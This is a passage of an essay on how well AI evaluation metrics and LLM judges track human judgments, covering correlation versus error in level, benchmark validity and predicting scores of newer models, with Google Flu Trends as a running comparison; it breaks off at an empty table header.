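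The correlation r is low in the case that matters most, when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that in this case no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. If a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge correctly marks 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the judge rejects, on average, nine wrong ones and nine right ones. Half of its rejections are therefore mistakes. The correlation is about 0.62, and the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 39%.

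In experiments on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which tests conversation, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used. Newly released models are often better than any available judge, and they are the ones people most want to evaluate. The limit doesn't apply when marking is easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference answer, provided the judge marks correctly more often than the model answers correctly.

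Dorner and colleagues also show how an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades two-choice questions by comparing a model's answers with its own, which are 80% correct. Two better models answer correctly every question the judge gets right and some that it gets wrong, for totals of 85% and 95%. The judge scores the first model at 95%, because they agree on the 80% they both got right and the 15% they both got wrong. It scores the second at 85%, because they agree on the same 80% but on only 5% that they both got wrong. The judge ranks the worse model higher because it marks a model wrong whenever the model correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

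### Error rates that differ between models

In that example, the judge's error rates differ between the two models. One set of human labels can be used for the Rogan–Gladen correction of many models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. If the rates differ, a shared correction can be worse than no correction.

Suppose evaluators test the judge on model A and measure a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Model A is right 50% of the time and scores 62.5%. Model B is right 45% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge catches half of them, so B scores about 70%. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 50% for A and 62% for B. B is really 5 points behind A, but the raw scores put it 8 points ahead and the corrected scores put it 12 points ahead. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1,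 which is 0.65 here, so it magnifies any error that the shared rates fail to remove.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
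|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the raw scores' mistake about two to three times as large, with confidence intervals that clearly excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right and roughly tripled the lead.

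These judges were very poor at grading Gemma 3. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 is zero for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often. For Gemma 3 it was only 0.09 with Mistral Large as the judge and 0.18 with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. On mathematics questions, the judges were better and their error rates differed less between models. The PPI++ estimate for those questions was within about a point of the true difference, which was close to zero, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen.

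Fiedler recommends publishing this measure of judge quality for every model in a comparison, and weakening the conclusions when it is low or varies between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimation method that lets a judge's error rates vary between different kinds of output. However, finding out whether the rates differ between models requires human labels for each model, which uses up much of the saving from a shared correction. Google could have corrected GFT with figures that the CDC already published every week, but someone has to pay for the labels for a new AI model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score.

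## Do AI metrics with high correlations also get the level right?

GFT's estimates for 2012–13 were far too high even though they correlated strongly with the clinics' figures, and any metric can fail this way. The practical case against validating AI metrics by correlation depends on how often they fail this way. If AI judges that correlate well with human scores nearly always score at about the right level too, correlation is a reasonable shortcut.

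Only studies that report both a correlation and a measure of error or agreement can answer this question. Few such studies exist, and they show a less severe problem than GFT's record would suggest.

### Fifty-four judges and two tests

The largest comparison, Nvidia's *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), tested 54 language models as judges on one task, deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer. The 1,994 answers came from four language models and covered six sets of questions, from reading comprehension to company documents. Three trained annotators scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference answer swapped the second time, and the team averaged the two scores.

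To pass the first test, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 managed it. The second test used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same score, after allowing for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which the two raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of answers. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

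Kappa (κ) falls when one rater is harsher than the other. Suppose a person gives half of the answers 0.5 and the other half 1, and a judge scores every answer half a point lower. The correlation (r) is 1, but κ is −0.33 because the two never give the same score, while chance alone would produce 25% agreement. For pass-or-fail grades, κ equals r if both graders pass the same share of answers, and is closer to zero than r if they don't.

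The annotators' kappa with one another averaged 0.80. Han and colleagues averaged each judge's kappa with the three annotators and failed any judge that fell more than one standard deviation below the human average. Of the 36 judges that had passed the correlation test, 27 passed this one. GPT-4o was among the nine that failed, with a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73.

Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge. This is true algebraically, but their data support it only weakly. The nine judges that failed had the nine lowest correlations of the 36, between 0.800 and 0.823. Raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have picked the same 27 judges without using kappa.

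The failures were also narrow. The nine judges' kappas ranged from 0.71 to 0.75, and the lowest kappa that passed was 0.753. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a slightly higher kappa, 0.754. This can happen because the human average and its standard deviation shift a little depending on which judge is in the comparison, and the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators.

To show why the second test is needed, the paper describes a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. None of the 54 real judges resembles it. In the full results, the judge with the widest gap between correlation and kappa is a weak one, AI21's Jamba Mini, with a correlation of 0.65 and a kappa of 0.50. Even a judge at exactly the right level would show some gap, because the correlations use the average of three annotators, which is less noisy than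 the individual scores used for the kappas.

Weaker judges with similar correlations can differ somewhat in kappa. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron Mini 4B had correlations of 0.670 and 0.671, but their kappas were 0.53 and 0.62. A required correlation of 0.80 would have excluded both.

A kappa of 0.73 does not show whether GPT-4o was too lenient or too harsh, or whether its errors would raise a model's average score by one point or ten. A study has to report errors in points to show this.

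### Judges' errors in points

The most favourable case is *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 510 tasks that require an image generator to follow a rule made up for the task, for example that an object's weight depends on its colour. Gemini 3 Pro judges each image, scoring it 0, 1 or 2 separately for following the rule, leaving unchanged what should stay the same, and looking good.

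To check the judge, five experts rated 100 images made by two of the models, Nano Banana Pro and Bagel. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.963 for the first model and 0.966 for the second. The MAE was between 0.06 and 0.11 points, depending on what was being scored. Bias cannot exceed the MAE, so the judge's average was within 0.11 points of the experts' average, or 5.5% of the scale. This is good evidence about level, and it took no extra work once the experts had rated the images.

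Getting the level right matters because one of the paper's main findings depends on it. Nano Banana Pro came first with 57.19 out of 100, which An and colleagues describe as short of a passing grade. If the pass mark were 60, a bias of 5.5 points could change whether the model passed, though the real bias is probably smaller.

An and colleagues also re-scored the models with a second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its scores were systematically lower, but it ranked the models in the same order, which they take as confirmation that their results don't depend on the judge. The agreement is some support for the order, but two judges whose scores differ systematically can't both have the level right, and identical rankings don't show which one does.

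At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 answers that a very small language model had given to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The judges' correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama's scores were too high by 23.0 points on average and Qwen's by 9.5, and their MAEs were 27.7 and 18.6 points.

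These judges got both the order and the level wrong, so they are not an example of a high correlation with the wrong level. The level is easier to fix than the order, because subtracting 23 points from Llama's ratings would correct their level but would not make Llama any better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Between the two judges, the one with the higher correlation also had the smaller error. Within Qwen's own results, the two measures hardly track each other:

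| Type of question | r | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.678 | 19.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.506 | 17.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.154 | 16.4 |
| Writing | 0.132 | 21.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.130 | 18.3 |

Qwen's correlation was highest on factual questions, where its error was the second largest. Its error was smallest on instruction following, where the correlation was 0.154. Similarly, when the study grouped the answers by how much randomness the small model had used to write them, the group with the lowest correlation, 0.184, had the smallest error, 14.7 points. These groups contain only 60 to 100 answers each, so the exact order may be luck. Range restriction could also partly explain the pattern.

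An AI judge whose scores correlate weakly with human scores can still get the average fairly right. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people worked with chatbots that the researchers had described to them accurately or misleadingly. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and three human raters then scored 54 submissions for each of three tasks. GPT-5's rank correlation with the average human score was 0.58 for copying an image, 0.17 for a message to an employer and 0.16 for funny acronyms.

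The human raters barely agreed with one another either, with an average correlation of 0.30, so the low agreement is partly due to the acronyms themselves. But GPT-5's average scores were not far from theirs, because errors in individual scores largely cancelled out. It gave an average of 3.85 to work done with OpenAI's models, compared with 3.52 from people, and 3.56 to work done with Anthropic's, compared with 3.40.

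Even these small biases matter when comparing the two companies. Work done with OpenAI's models led by 0.29 points in GPT-5's scores and by 0.12 in the human scores. Morabito and colleagues found that the difference between the two biases was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it was larger than the lead in the human scores.

### Judges in health care

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the 2026 review that found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94, covers 134 studies and also reports agreement between LLM judges and human experts. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78. The share of cases on which the judge and experts agreed ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

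The median kappa is higher than the median correlation of 0.69, but the two medians mostly describe different judges doing different tasks. Researchers tend to use kappa when the judge assigns labels and correlation when it gives scores, so the difference doesn't show that judges are better at getting the level right than the order.

MedVAL, one of the studies it covers, reports both a correlation and a measure of agreement. A judge trained for the project reached a correlation of 0.83 on a set of clinical summaries, and the kappa for sorting outputs into four levels of clinical risk was 0.67. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is loose even within this one study.

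Simple agreement rates can mislead too. In one study the judge and the experts agreed 80% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59. If that is the ordinary, unweighted kappa, it implies that they would have agreed on about 51% of cases by chance. A judge that labels every answer "safe" will agree with experts 90% of the time if they label 90% of the answers safe, but it will miss every dangerous answer and its kappa will be zero.

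The review also describes two cases in which AI graders gave scores that were too high. An automated examiner for medical students graded leniently until researchers told it to mark more strictly. In another study, LLM judges checking diagnostic codes confused chronic conditions with new ones, which inflated the estimated performance of the models they were grading.

### Code that passes its tests

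Metrics that don't use LLM judges can also get the level wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it works. In practice, a patch also has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, so an agent that scores 60% may be able to deal with fewer than 60% of such problems.

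METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

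Even after this generous adjustment, the tests' pass rate was 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 2.7 points. Of the models' 475 attempts, 265 (56%) passed the tests, so the maintainers would not have accepted close to half of the passing patches. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

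Nearly all the disagreement was over patches that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this on patches for 27 of the problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one.

The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually get to revise a patch after feedback, and METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the faults.

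A constant gap of 24 points would not matter to someone tracking progress over time, because the trend would still be right. METR therefore also compared how fast the two rates had risen. The table shows how much higher the tests' figures were than the maintainers', with standard errors in brackets.

| Patches included | Gap in level (points) | Gap in trend (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
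| Adjusted, only models that were the best when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn project | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx project | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| All, not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |

The gap in level is large in every row, but the gap in trend is not always in the same direction. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the tests' pass rate. The overall gap in trend is 9.6 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 20. Leaving out the adjustment, which divides the maintainers' rates by 0.68, makes this gap look more certain, but it also automatically flattens the maintainers' trend. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak, which seems right.

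The benchmark's level was therefore clearly too high as a measure of the share of problems solved to a maintainer's satisfaction. It is still unclear whether its scale was also wrong, so that it exaggerated progress as GFT exaggerated the rise of an epidemic.

METR did not report a correlation, which would not have meant much with only five models. The test-based ranking may also have been partly wrong. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially weaker in quality than that of Anthropic's models, so maintainers could well rank those two differently. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

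People relied on the level of benchmark scores. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down. This surprised its researchers, partly because the best models of the time solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. They think the gap between passing the benchmark's tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

### Predicting the results of experiments

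Language models can also stand in for the participants in an experiment. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The team had GPT-4 simulate how such a sample would respond to each version of the survey, and used the difference between the simulated groups' responses as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The team later published the work in *Nature* as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

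A correlation of 0.85 is impressive, and it could help a campaign choose the most persuasive of several messages. But the campaign can't use it to work out how large a message's effect would be, or whether even the best message is worth the cost.

Another weakness of correlation across many experiments is that it depends partly on which group in each experiment counts as the treatment, and that choice is often arbitrary. If message A beats message B by 3 points, B's effect relative to A is −3. Suppose the predicted effects in three experiments are 4, 3 and 2, and the actual effects are 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is −1. If the researchers had defined the second experiment the other way round, its predicted and actual effects would both be −3, and the correlation would be 0.85. The errors are the same size in both versions, so the MAE does not change.

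Vivalt (2026) focused on prediction errors in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave newer models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect without simulating participants. The models had no internet access, and each was tested only on studies whose results came out after its training data ended. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers.

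Vivalt expresses effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so an effect of 0.1 SD is a tenth of the typical spread between people. GPT-6 Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD and its mean absolute error was 0.098 SD. Whether that is good depends on how large the effects were, since anyone can make small errors when predicting small effects. Vivalt therefore compared the model with two simple methods, much as Yang and colleagues compared GFT with the previous week's figure:

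| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.040 |

The model's mean squared error was about 39% below that of the better simple method. Some of the remaining error comes from sampling error in the studies' own results. For the effects where Vivalt could subtract sampling error, the model's error was 0.015, compared with 0.032 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the prediction.

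The predictions also had roughly the right scale. Vivalt fitted lines to the predictions and results, and the slopes for the three newest models were between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would be ideal. If Vivalt regressed the results on the predictions, as is usual in such checks, these slopes mean that the models slightly exaggerated the differences between effects. The comparable slope for GFT in 2012–13 was about 0.47.

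The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, but for the oldest, GPT-5.1, they did so only 65% of the time. A few papers account for much of the error. All the studies had detailed published plans, so less well-documented experiments may be harder to predict.

None of this shows whether GPT-4's simulated effects in 2024 were the right size. The models, experiments and method were all different, and asking a model directly for an effect may give estimates closer to the right size than combining the responses of simulated people.

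Studies of simulated participants have reached mixed conclusions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. The best model's predictions for studies it had not seen were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers. Matching a distribution is a stricter target than correlation because it requires getting the level and spread of the answers right.

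However, a model can match how people answer without matching how a treatment changes their answers, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) indicates. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated participants as sometimes close to real ones but unreliable, and proposes combining model predictions with human data rather than replacing it.

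### How often high correlation and wrong level coincide

The table includes only studies that compare a metric with people's judgments or with real results.

| Study | Correlation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.96–0.97 | MAE of 0.06–0.11 on a scale of 0 to 2 |
| Han and colleagues, 27 judges that passed | 0.83–0.88 | κ of 0.75–0.81 |
| Han and colleagues, 9 judges that failed | 0.80–0.82 | κ of 0.71–0.75 |
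| Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 | 0.85 | not comparable |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two judges | 0.28 and 0.34 | 23.0 and 9.5 points too high out of 100 |
| Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.33 and 0.15 points too high on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| METR, automated tests | none reported | 24.2 percentage points too high |

No judge in the table has both a very high correlation and a badly wrong level. The closest are the nine judges that failed Han and colleagues' second test. They make up a quarter of the judges with correlations of at least 0.80, and they failed narrowly. The judge in the model-editing study described in the first section had high correlations and nearly the right averages. The large errors in level come from two judges that also had poor correlations, and from a benchmark for which nobody had reported a correlation.

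A quarter is not an estimate of how often this happens in general, because these studies are not a random sample of AI metrics. All 54 of Han and colleagues' judges did the same fairly easy task and were given the right answer. Researchers who validate a judge for their own benchmark also have a reason to publish figures that make it look good. Many papers report a correlation and nothing about level, so any errors in level would not show up here.

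The evidence so far suggests that a judge with a correlation above 0.9 usually gets the level about right on answers that people have already rated. The same was probably true of GFT in 2008.

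## Does a correlation found on past models hold for new ones?

Lazer and colleagues trace the 2009 failure to the way Google chose its queries. When 50 million candidates are compared with only 1,152 data points, some will follow flu just because they share its season, as "high school basketball" did. Lazer and colleagues conclude that the original GFT was "part flu detector, part winter detector". It worked while flu came in winter but missed almost all of the spring outbreak.

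On this account, the correlation of 0.97 was a fair description of GFT in ordinary winters, and the mistake was to extrapolate from those winters. People who validate an AI metric on existing models and then use it to score new ones are also extrapolating.

### Why a held-out season was not enough

"High school basketball" was not in the model. Lazer and colleagues write that Google threw such queries out, but Ginsberg and colleagues report that they ranked below the cut-off of 45. Any winter component must therefore have come from queries about illness, such as those for cold remedies, which people presumably search for more when colds are common.

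Chance is a smaller part of the problem than testing 50 million queries suggests. If every query had been random noise, with each week independent of the last, the best of them would typically have had a correlation of about 0.46 with flu over 128 weeks in one region. GFT's average correlation over those weeks was 0.90. A query can reach a high correlation much more easily by following the same seasonal pattern as flu. Testing in nine regions did little to rule out such queries, because the 128 weeks covered only four winters and winter reaches all nine regions at about the same time.

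Suppose one group of searches rises only with flu and another only with cold weather. In an ordinary winter, flu visits rise by three percentage points, both groups of searches rise, and a model based on either group, or on any mixture of the two, estimates the increase correctly. All of these models would do equally well on another ordinary winter. But if flu visits rise by two points in May, the flu-based model estimates a rise of two points, the cold-weather model estimates none, and a half-and-half mixture estimates one.

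Google's held-out weeks came from ordinary flu seasons. Testing on them could catch a query that had matched flu by luck, which would probably not have lasted into 2007–08, but not one that matched because it was also seasonal.

It is unclear how much of the correlation came from the season. Flu peaks in different weeks in different years, so a model that followed only the calendar would probably not have reached 0.97. Cook and colleagues' explanation, that people searched less for complications of flu during the pandemic, doesn't depend on the season, but it also describes a relationship that held in earlier outbreaks and not in the pandemic. Neither explanation accounts for 2012–13, when GFT overestimated an ordinary winter outbreak.

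### General capability as a shared cause

A language model trained with more data and computing power tends to score higher on almost every benchmark. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models in much the same order without measuring the same thing, just as flu cases and unrelated searches can both rise in winter.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how much this affects AI safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and found the weighted sum of those scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, which they call the capabilities score, accounts for 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, counting higher benchmark scores as safer.

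| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored by an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Conversation, scored by users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
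| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The amount of computing used in training predicts some of these scores just as well, with a correlation of 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a better score on either test, and present the score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability, because they found it hard to guess which benchmarks would have a high one.

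Two measures of the same property can correlate very differently with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score partly measures accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models.

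A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really know more about ethics. But a correlation between two such benchmarks doesn't prove that they share anything besides capability. If ETHICS and TruthfulQA had only capability in common, their correlation with each other would still be about 0.67, the product of their correlations with capability (0.822 × 0.812). The average correlation between Ren and colleagues' tests of general ability was almost the same, at 0.675.

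A partial correlation removes the shared cause. If x and y are two benchmarks and g is general capability, it is

r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg·r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

For these two benchmarks, an observed correlation of 0.67 would give a partial correlation of zero, 0.75 would give about 0.25, and 0.90 would give 0.70. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. Correlations above 0.9 between a new benchmark and an established one are therefore hard to explain by capability alone, but capability alone could easily explain many weaker ones.

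### Convergent and discriminant validity

A validation should check two properties, which social scientists have long called convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with measures of different concepts. GFT's 2008 validation tested only convergent validity. A test of discriminant validity would have checked whether GFT's estimates followed flu more closely than they followed, for example, sales of winter coats.

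In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities such as reasoning and 39 on safety topics such as bias. They ran 53 models on all of them and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure. They excluded eight that barely separated the models or whose rankings depended on how models had to format answers, then compared the model rankings from the other 48.

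The capability benchmarks passed the convergent test but largely failed the discriminant one, with summarisation the only exception. Model rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with rankings on another reasoning benchmark. One ability score per model also predicted answers to individual reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two scores did.

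Many safety benchmarks did poorly on the convergent test. Two benchmarks on bias, or two on refusing harmful requests, often had a correlation near or below zero. This is not necessarily a fault, since bias may be several different things. But benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on their own topic, which is consistent with what Ren and colleagues had found.

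The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They also found that BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

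Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they are scored in the same way. Among the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues could predict how similar two benchmarks' rankings were from whether both used an LLM judge, but not from whether they measured the same concept. When they distinguished three scoring formats instead of two, concept did matter, but less than format. Agreement between two benchmarks scored by LLM judges is therefore weaker evidence that they measure the same concept than it seems.

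Benchmarks can also pass discriminant tests. Benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers would have hoped. The study did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks, so it can't show whether reasoning and knowledge benchmarks have anything else in common.

Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and the main findings held in both groups, which is some evidence that correlations found on past models hold for new ones. Reasoning and knowledge have so far improved together from one generation of models to the next. A benchmark of one can stand in for the other until someone builds a model that is much better at one than the other, and we can't predict when that will happen from a correlation calculated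 on earlier models.

### Weeks and models

Flu researchers gained a new data point every week, while AI researchers have to wait for new models. Those models come in families that share training data and methods, so they are not independent data points. GFT's weekly data points were not independent either, but a validation based on 12 models uses much less data.

For a correlation of 0.92 across 12 independent models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.98. If the models are so closely related that they provide only as much information as six independent ones, the interval widens to about 0.43 to 0.99. Desai and colleagues account for this relatedness by resampling whole families of models when they calculate uncertainty, but few validations of a single metric include enough models to do the same.

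The cases used to compare models can be just as scarce. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) had language models forecast how changes such as new staff rosters or an AI voice agent would affect simulated bank call centres. To validate the benchmark, they also had models forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between results on the simulated and real changes was 0.92.

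Removing any one model left the correlation at 0.90 or higher, but removing two of the 33 changes, both at the same US bank, lowered it to 0.73. Siddiqui and Perera had also used that bank's call records as an outside check on their simulator, so these two cases may resemble the simulation unusually closely. Most of the other changes did not involve call centres. Resampling the 33 changes gave a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92 for the correlation.

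Some evidence suggests that the correlation reflects more than general capability. If better models were better at everything, any sensible ranking of them should predict which ones forecast well. The benchmark put 89% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for price and 60% for Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. Price is a crude measure of capability, though, and Siddiqui and Perera caution that part of the agreement may come from how well models judge their own uncertainty. Both rankings cover the same 12 models, so the test also can't show whether the benchmark will rank later models correctly.

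### Unseen models of similar strength

Researchers can simulate the arrival of new models by setting some existing ones aside. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, shortened 15 benchmarks to 35% of their questions, using the answers of 11 models to decide which questions to keep. They favoured questions that separate models well and that larger models in a family get right more often than smaller ones. They then tested the short versions on three models that had not been used in the selection. These three models moved by only one place on average in a ranking of 14.

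This supports extrapolation, but the test was easy. The three models had the same architecture as some of the 11 but lacked their final stage of training, so they were related to those models and not stronger than them. Shortening the benchmarks also changed the scores far more than the ranking. Averaged over all subjects, the best of the 11 models scored 69.1% on the full benchmarks and 92.3% on the shortened ones, while the weakest fell from 28.5% to 15.2%, so the gap between them nearly doubled. In mathematics, the top model gained almost 34 points. Kendall's τ between the full and shortened rankings was still 0.93.

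Qian and colleagues also count agreement with other benchmarks in the same field as a sign of quality. This tests convergent validity but not discriminant validity (whether a benchmark correlates less with benchmarks of other abilities), so a benchmark that measured only general capability could do well.

Recht and colleagues tested existing image classifiers on rebuilt test sets and found that the classifiers' rankings held. This is good evidence about how existing models rank on new questions, but not about whether a correlation holds when a newly released model is scored on the same questions.

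### Stronger models

A pandemic was a rare event for GFT, but AI metrics are normally used in unfamiliar conditions, because the models people most want to evaluate are usually better than all the ones used to validate the metrics.

An early study, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), tried to predict language models' scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Its predictions were accurate (R² above 0.9) for prompts with more worked examples than any in its data. They were much less accurate for a larger model than those in the data, though adding a tenth of the new results to the data helped considerably.

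The most direct evidence comes from attempts to make benchmarks cheaper to run. Researchers run a model on a few dozen questions instead of thousands and predict its full score with a formula fitted to earlier models. Google chose its queries in much the same way.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark. Every method could use a new model's answers to 50 questions. The simplest method picked the questions at random and reported the share the model got right, without using earlier models' results. The best method tried thousands of random sets of questions, fitted a regression to each, and kept the set that most accurately predicted earlier models' scores.

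When the new models were drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, the best method missed the full score by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the simple average missed by 4.8. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The best method's error rose to 12.8 points, and it did worse than the simple average on all 19 benchmarks. The simple average's error stayed about the same, at 4.6 points.

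Using 200 questions instead of 50 reduced the simple average's error to 2.0 points, but the regression's error was still 11.1 points. Since the regression's error remained large with more questions, it was mostly systematic. The formula described how a few answers relate to the full score among weak models, and that relationship was different among strong ones.

One of the more elaborate methods, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), did hold up. AIPW, which is related to prediction-powered inference, uses earlier models to predict the new model's answers, then corrects the prediction by how far off it was on the questions the new model answered. Its error on stronger models was 4.0 points, and it beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The gain is modest, and Zhang and colleagues found that it shrinks as the new model becomes less like the old ones. Asking 100 random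 questions instead of 50 reduced the error further, to 3.1 points.

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test and added a second kind of unseen model, from a developer's family that was missing from the data. Their own method is more accurate than these methods on familiar models. The table shows the average error in percentage points, and then the rank correlation between predicted and true scores. Each method used 10% of a benchmark's questions.

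| Method | Models like the earlier ones | Models from a new family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
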